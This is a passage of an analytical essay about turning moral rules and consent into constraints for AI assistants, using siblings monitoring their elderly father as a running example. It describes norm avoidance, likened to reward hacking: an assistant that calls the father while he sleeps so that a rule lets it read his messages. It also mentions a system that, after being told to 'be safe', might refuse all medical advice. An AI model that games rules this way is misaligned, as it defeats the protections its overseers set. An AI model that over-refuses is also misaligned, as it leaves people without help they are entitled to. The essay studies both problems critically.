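However, the limit applies to the average cost. A harmless response has a negative cost, so one response with a cost of 9 and nine with a cost of −1 average zero. For the father, nine discreet answers don't make up for one that reveals his diagnosis. The cost model also learns from the pooled judgements of many people, and if they disagree about what counts as harm, a single cost per response doesn't show who objected.

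In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model criticise and revise its own responses using a list of written principles. A model then used such principles to compare pairs of responses, and these comparisons replaced human judgements of harmlessness in the next stage of training. Written principles are easier to inspect than human judgements, but the model's behaviour still depends on what it learned from applying them.

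Anthropic's current constitution for Claude relies mostly on judgement, but includes a short list of hard constraints. They limit what Claude itself may do and don't require it to prevent others from doing the same things, so they are side constraints in Nozick's sense. They also can't conflict, because Claude can satisfy all of them by refusing. The siblings' assistant can't satisfy all its rules by refusing if one of them requires it to make sure that someone would notice a fall.

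Principles can also come from the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them, and kept those with broad support across groups with different opinions. A model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on the developer's own, and was about as capable. But selecting for agreement removes the principles that divide people, so the list gives the least guidance on the questions they disagree about most. Language models already follow instructions less accurately when users' requests conflict, as Yang and colleagues found in their simulated offices.

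### Exaggerating to get one's way

Learning from examples works best if the examples are honest. When a machine serves one person, that person has an incentive to teach it accurately. Researchers call this an *assistance game*, in which both players share the goal of the person doing well, but at first only the person knows what that involves. When the machine serves several people, each can gain by giving examples that skew it toward their own interests.

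Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study this problem. In their basic version, several people demonstrate what they want and a robot then acts on some combination of their wishes, such as the sum of their payoffs or the payoff of whoever is worst off. Person $h$ cares about both phases:

$$U_h = \alpha_h V_h(\text{own demonstrations}) + (1-\alpha_h)\, V_h(\text{robot's later behaviour})$$

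$V_h$ measures how good the behaviour is for that person, and $\alpha_h$ is the weight of the teaching phase. They call a method of learning *straightforward* if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Using a 1973 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, they show that when $\alpha$ is small enough, the only straightforward methods that don't rely on chance are those that give the robot just two possible courses of action and those in which one person chooses for everybody. If the method can use chance, a lottery can pick the person who chooses or the two courses of action.

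If the assistant averages what people show it, they can get their way by exaggerating. Suppose Ana wants the camera on for 6 hours a day and Ben demonstrates 10. If Ana honestly demonstrates 6, the assistant chooses 8. If she demonstrates 2, it chooses 6, which is what she wants. In general, she can get the number of hours she wants by demonstrating twice that number minus whatever Ben demonstrates. Ben can do the same, and their demonstrations soon have little to do with how long either wants the camera on.

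Fickinger and colleagues used this target to search for dishonest demonstrations in a simulated world with two people and 30 squares. Honest demonstrations were best for the second person when the first person cared about something they both valued. When the first person cared only about something that didn't matter to the second, the search found a misleading route that served the second person better.

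However, lying also hurts the person who lies, because demonstrations have real effects. While Ana teaches the assistant, she has to live with 2 hours of camera instead of 6. If this lowers her payoff by 0.3 a day and the lie raises it by 0.1 a day afterwards, she gains overall only if the assistant acts for more than three times as long as it learns. Fickinger and colleagues explore this effect in a version where people take turns controlling the robot and receive a reward each time. The robot can choose whose turn it is and when to act by itself. Their method uses this control to encourage people to reveal their full preferences, and it comes close to the best total payoff.

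In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) make the condition more precise. They call a game *collegial* if people obtain a large enough share of the rewards through their own actions. In such a game, people's work straightforwardly reveals what they want, and Gibbard's theorem is no longer an obstacle. This is a problem for AI assistants, whose purpose is to do people's work for them. As the siblings' assistant does more for them, it has less reason to trust their examples.

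People also have less reason to avoid a lie when it harms only someone else. If Ben pretends to dislike the camera, he has to go without it for a while, but if he teaches the assistant that reading his father's messages is harmless, he gives up nothing and his father loses privacy. Rossi and Mattei ask who should decide the ethical boundary for an AI system. When the system learns that boundary from examples, it is reasonable to require that they come from the person the boundary protects, or at least from someone who wouldn't gain by moving it.

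### Learning the values of a group

If the siblings are honest but have different values, averaging their examples may produce a policy that suits none of them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead look for groups of people with similar values and learn a policy for each group.

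They assume that people roughly agree on what each value means, and differ in how much weight they give it. Person $j$'s score for a course of action $\tau$ is

$$\sum_{v} w_j^{v} A_v(\tau)$$

where $A_v(\tau)$ measures how well $\tau$ fits the value $v$, and the weights $w_j^v$ are positive and add up to 1. The program shows people two courses of action and asks which fits each value better, and which they prefer overall. It then repeats three steps:

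1. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers.
2. It adjusts the groups' weights and its estimate of what each value means.
3. It improves the groups' policies and uses the resulting behaviour to ask new questions.

Asking people to compare options has an advantage over watching them act. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that a program trained on good behaviour may learn to recognise the best option without learning to rank the others. Such an assistant would be unable to pick the least bad option after a mistake, when only bad ones remain.

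They tested the program in two simulated domains. In one, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination, the safety of pedestrians and the comfort of the ride. The table compares the new program with an earlier algorithm for learning from preferences over several objectives, averaged over ten runs:

| | Firefighters | Car |
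| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of weights among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found by the new program | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Overall preferences predicted correctly, new program | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Overall preferences predicted correctly, earlier algorithm | 92.2% | 89.0% |

The new program was also better at learning what the values mean, though its accuracy varied between them. In the car test, it reproduced 88% of people's comparisons about safety and 75% of those about comfort, compared with 75% and 65% for the earlier algorithm.

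These tests favoured the method because the simulated people fitted its assumptions. They shared one meaning for each value and formed their preferences by weighing and adding. Real siblings may disagree about whether location sharing invades their father's privacy at all, and no set of weights on "privacy" would capture that disagreement. The averages can also hide poor results for individuals. In the car test, the program could be right about 26 people 94% of the time and do no better than a coin toss for the other two, and still average 90.8%. If those two were the only ones who objected to a camera, their group's policy might well include it.

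The weights are also finite, so they can't represent someone who would never give up consent for speed. They may predict such a person's everyday choices very well but fail when a large gain in speed would require overriding consent.

### Getting around a norm

Another way to keep limits separate from preferences is to write the norms down and let the agent learn how to follow them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz's 2026 doctoral thesis, combines a learning agent with advisers modelled on the Jiminy design. The advisers decide whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the agent learns from their decisions while it does its task, driving a simulated taxi. Since writing down every exception by hand would be slow, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons a norm might not apply.

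A learning agent can learn to exploit exceptions to a norm. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which a program collects rewards without doing what its designers wanted. His tests distinguish cases where something external defeats the norm from cases where the agent defeats it.

Suppose the siblings' assistant may read their father's messages only if he hasn't answered the phone all day. If the assistant is rewarded for keeping the siblings informed, it could learn to call only while he is asleep. The rule as written would then let it read the messages, and its record would show no violations. The siblings could add that an exception doesn't count if the assistant caused it, but the assistant would then need a record of why each call went unanswered.

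## From moral words to variables

A rule about unanswered phone calls is easy to check because the phone logs them. But most moral rules contain words like "private", "harm" or "consent", which no sensor detects. Hard constraints, CP-nets and voting rules all assume that someone has already supplied the values of the features they use.

Because of this gap, Greene and colleagues suspected that machines would need something like general intelligence to apply moral rules in full. Their example is the rule "don't lie". If the assistant tells the father that Ben is busy, whether it is lying depends on what it knows about Ben's afternoon and what it expects the father to conclude. Other moral theories have the same problem. A consequentialist machine would have to represent every action open to it, and a machine modelled on virtue would have to recognise which features of its situation call for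 a response. Greene and colleagues add that people have no "ethical subroutine" either, since moral judgement relies on parts of the brain that also do other things.

### One rule, many decisions

Encoding the rule "Do not monitor him without consent" requires someone to decide what counts as consent, even if it is convenient to treat consent as a single yes-or-no feature.

*Contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is a useful starting point. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of its context. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models judge privacy, lists the person's consent, confidentiality and purpose as examples of such terms. For the father, the designer has to answer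 at least these questions:

| Part of the rule | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| Monitor | Does a wrist sensor count if it sends nothing until he falls? Does a record of when he opens the fridge? |
| Him | Does the rule also protect a friend who visits while the camera is on? |
| Without | Must he agree beforehand, or can he approve afterwards? |
| Consent | What must he have understood? Who decides if he is confused? Does a "yes" count if Ben threatened to stop visiting? How long does it last? |

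Consent is also specific to a particular use. With three devices, three siblings who might see the data and two purposes (emergencies and everyday reassurance), the father has 18 separate permissions to grant or refuse. Each needs at least three values, because he may have granted it, refused it or never been asked. If each permission lasts three months, the assistant has to request 72 renewals a year, which is itself intrusive. Asking about all three siblings together would cut this to 24, but then the father couldn't share his location with Ana and keep it from Ben.

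Whatever the designer decides, the assistant detects only a sign of consent, such as a tap on a button marked "Agree". Ben could tap it on his father's phone. A hard constraint then guarantees only that someone tapped the button before the camera came on, but the siblings wanted to guarantee their father's consent. Limits on risk have the same problem. If 8% of the recorded agreements aren't real consent, relying on one carries an 8% risk of filming without consent, which breaks a 5% limit even if the camera never malfunctions. An assistant that ignores this source of error will wrongly report that it has complied.

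On Nissenbaum's theory, privacy depends on whether a flow of information is appropriate, so the variable should represent appropriateness even if another is easier to measure. *Position* (2025) criticises research on language models for equating privacy with sharing as little as possible, and for treating a breach of legal rules as a breach of privacy. Sending the father's records to a hospital that needs them can be appropriate, although sending nothing would share less.

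### Leaving the words to a language model

A designer can now leave the word "monitoring" in the rule and have a language model decide which requests count as monitoring. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a similar case from 2023, in which an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue because a law prohibited books that depict "sex acts".

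Models often agree on moral questions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all five reached the same verdict on 79. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.78 overall but 0.08 on the other 21 scenarios. Some of this gap is inevitable because Madur selected those 21 for disagreement. When the models reasoned before answering, agreement rose on the 21 but barely changed overall. Some increase on the 21 would be expected anyway, since cases selected for disagreement in one run tend to show less of it in the next. Madur wrote the scenarios and had no independent standard for correct verdicts.

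Agreement is lower when models apply written rules to difficult cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 agreed on 68% of the responses. Given how often each found a problem, they would have agreed on about 51% by chance. The test scenarios forced a choice between values, so the models would probably agree more often about ordinary requests. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the deliberate omissions violated the requirement to be factually accurate. Someone who programs "don't lie" also has to decide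 whether deliberate omissions count as lies.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested five smaller models on 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the scenarios. This can reflect only modest disagreement, because five independent judges who each give the usual answer 87% of the time will be split in half of all cases. But for two rules, including one about desiring only "humanity's benefit", the models were split in more than 85% of scenarios. Five independent judges would be split that often if each gave the usual answer only about 68% of the time.

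He and colleagues then told the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules, for example narrowly by their wording or broadly by their purpose. This generally reduced disagreement, though the instructions that worked varied from rule to rule. The siblings could likewise specify how to interpret "monitoring". A record of when the father opens the fridge might not count as monitoring on a narrow reading, but it would on a broad one if the rule's purpose is to let him live unobserved.

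A model's verdict can also depend on who describes the case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 everyday conflicts from an online forum to test four models that are now old. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repeating the question did. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) varied only the framing of the prompt and found that models contradicted themselves in anywhere from almost none to 78% of cases.

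Making a model more consistent may not make it more impartial. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training made a model's verdicts steadier when the order of presentation changed. But when both sides told the story in turn, the rate at which the model sided with whoever was telling it fell only from 45.3% to 44.0%. Such a model might agree with Ben that he is checking on his father, and with his father that Ben is snooping. Four carefully chosen examples in the prompt lowered the rate to 26.8%.

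Models' answers are also an unreliable guide to how most people use a word. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' and people's answers to questions of legal interpretation and found at best a moderate correlation.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues would object even if every model agreed. When a word has several reasonable meanings, a model that picks one is making a value judgement, but its answer looks like a neutral application of the rule. A judge who does this has to give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. Definitions help only with *ambiguity*, where a word has several distinct meanings, and often leave *vagueness*, where the meaning is clear but its boundary isn't. The siblings can stipulate that phone calls count as monitoring if their purpose is to check up on their father, but that doesn't settle how much checking up a friendly call may include. The assistant should therefore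 ask the father about borderline cases rather than decide them silently.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes taking the final decision away from the model and enforcing privacy norms in the surrounding system's architecture. This would prevent a persuasive request from overriding a norm, but someone would still have to state the norm in terms the system can check.

### Asking people what they think is right

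Someone has to supply the moral order, and that means answering many questions. With 20 features, there are 380 possible dependencies to ask about. Once the designer knows which of them matter, the tables may still have up to 160 rows to fill in, as in the earlier example. Few families would answer 540 questions, so the designer has to choose which ones to ask.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no neutral way to turn moral words into variables. To learn whether someone values integrity, one might ask whether they would keep a promise under pressure. But one already needs some idea of what integrity is to see that this question is relevant.

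People's answers may also be unreliable. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. This is only indirect evidence about CP-nets, because the participants weren't filling in conditional tables. Some of their choices might fit a CP-net better than a standard model, since a CP-net can leave options unranked.

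Moral orders are probably harder to elicit than tastes. Someone who doesn't know whether she prefers red wine or white can try both, but Ana can't override her father's refusal just to find out what she thinks of it. To compare filming him with and without his consent, all else equal, she must also imagine that he would trust her equally in both cases, although the loss of trust may be one of her reasons for objecting. And she can be wrong about what she is morally allowed to do to her father, whereas she can hardly be wrong about which wine she likes. A good interview should therefore ask for her reasons and give her a chance to reconsider.

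*Ethics2vec* suggests inferring people's values from the automated decisions they accept. A fall alarm, for example, has to trade missed falls against false alarms. If its designers chose the best setting by their own standards, then

$$\frac{L_{FP}}{L_{FN}} = \frac{d\,\mathrm{TPR}}{d\,\mathrm{FPR}} \cdot \frac{P_P}{P_N}$$

where $L_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $L_{FN}$ the cost of a missed fall. $P_P$ and $P_N$ are the shares of checks in which there is and isn't a fall. The derivative measures how quickly the share of falls detected rises with the share of false alarms as the alarm becomes more sensitive. If there is a fall in 1% of checks and the derivative is 2, the ratio is about 0.02, so a missed fall counts as much as 50 false alarms.

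The method attributes this ratio to anyone who accepts the alarm, which is questionable. Ana may never have thought about the setting, or there may have been no other alarm in the shop. In the paper's example, a driver in Naples who accepts a car trained in the Arizona desert implicitly gives human life less weight than the car's designers did. The driver may just have trusted the manufacturer. Tests on simulated decisions show that the method can recover a designer's ratio, but not that users share it.

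### Are preferences the wrong material?

Some critics think better questions wouldn't be enough. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton criticised the assumption that a system which follows people's preferences will also respect their values. In Li's summary, they argue that developers have to discuss what the preferences should represent, and that a system should follow norms that suit its purpose and take account of everyone with a stake in it. The siblings' assistant would then start from what a good carer does rather than from what the siblings want.

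Edelman, Zhi-Xuan, Franklin and colleagues object that a preference order can record an addiction or a passing fad as easily as a value. A separate CP-net for the moral order only partly answers this objection, because Cai could still enter his dislike of ugly cameras in its tables as a moral principle.

They also object that preference orders leave out reasons. A table that ranks "no camera" first is the same whether the siblings worry about their father's dignity or about the electricity bill. If he offers to pay the bill, only the second reason disappears, but the table doesn't record which reason the siblings had.

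Edelman and colleagues also argue against relying on plain text. If developers add "be safe" to a list of principles after an accident, the system might start refusing to give any medical advice. They recommend *thick models of value*, which build in some view of what counts as a value or how values justify one another. In one such method, people discuss a hard case with a language model, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The method records what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether it is compassionate, and leaves out slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

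Defenders of formal models can reply that people can inspect, dispute and correct such models. Greene and colleagues wanted a much more explicit model of ethical principles than existing techniques provided, partly so that the principles could evolve. If the father finds a row that lets Ben use the camera at night, he can demand a change, and a program can list every outcome the change affects. Edelman and colleagues' own complaint about written principles supports this reply. When a system that follows such principles gives harmful advice, they say, it is hard to tell whether it misunderstood "helpful", "safe" or how the two interact.

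This is a good reply about the tables, but an inspector can approve every row and still miss a faulty consent button. CP-nets can also hide which feature takes precedence. People can't easily argue about a row without knowing the reason for it, so designers should record that reason and when somebody last reviewed it. People need this information to correct the ranking, even though the program can rank outcomes without it. With these additions, an ordering may be adequate for an assistant that only chooses between a few settings in one home, though it would be a poor theory of what the siblings value.

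### When moral views change

Rossi and Mattei ask how an AI system's ethical boundary could change with the community around it. Recording the reasons for a decision makes some revisions easy. If the siblings ruled out the camera because strangers could hack it, they can reconsider when a secure one becomes available, even though their values haven't changed.

Changes in the values themselves are harder to judge. Edelman and colleagues point out that in a preference model, the shift from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like any other change in a ranking. They suggest treating a new value as an improvement if, for example, it corrects an error or omission in the old one. The siblings would correct an omission by moving from "keep him safe" to "keep him safe in ways he can accept", but not by simply getting used to the camera.

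An assistant that adapts to whatever the siblings currently approve can't tell these changes apart. Suppose the father agreed to two hours of camera use a day, and the siblings increase this by 10% every month. After a year the camera is on for more than six hours a day, although no single increase exceeded 35 minutes. The assistant should therefore compare each request with what the father last agreed to, not with last month's setting.

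The meaning of a rule can also become fixed too early. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this *interpretive lock-in* and note that judges sometimes avoid it by deciding only the case before them. If the siblings decide that the fall sensor doesn't count as monitoring, the assistant could record this only for that sensor and leave the definition of monitoring open.

### Several systems in one home

The father's phone, camera and fall sensor may each come with their own software. Rossi and Mattei would ideally like any combination of ethically bounded systems to be ethically bounded too. They think it more realistic to hope that we can at least infer something about the whole system from the behaviour of its parts.

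How much we learn from checking each program separately depends on the constraint. If no program ever switches on a microphone, the home as a whole never does. But three programs that each control one device can together put the father under all three kinds of monitoring, although none does so alone. A duty can fail in a similar way. If one program switches off the camera because the fall sensor is on, and at the same moment another switches off the sensor because the camera is on, nothing will detect a fall, even though each program checked that something would.

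Limits on risk combine more predictably. If program $i$ has a probability of at most $\delta_i$ of violating a constraint, then

$$P(\text{at least one program violates it}) \le \sum_i \delta_i$$

however the risks are related. Three programs with a 5% limit each could therefore have a combined risk of up to 15%. To keep the total at 5%, the designers could give each program a limit of 1.67%, or 0.25% if there were twenty. However, this covers only violations that a single program commits. One program might reveal which days the father visits a clinic, and another that he has started to buy headscarves. Neither reveals that he has cancer, but together they might. Someone has to check what the siblings receive from all the programs combined.

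### From research to use

The main studies of CP-nets as moral models used random nets or survey answers, and Svegliato and colleagues tested their constraints on whole plans only on a simulated car. These studies don't report a system in everyday use. In 2018, Rossi and Mattei described two existing approaches to ethically bounded AI, both from research projects in which they had taken part. Someone may still have deployed such a model, since companies needn't publish how their products rank options.

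Some AI developers already use written principles. Edelman and colleagues cite Constitutional AI and OpenAI's Model Spec as examples of values represented as text. Developers who rely on such documents do not need to translate every moral word into a variable in advance, but the model must interpret those words each time it applies them.
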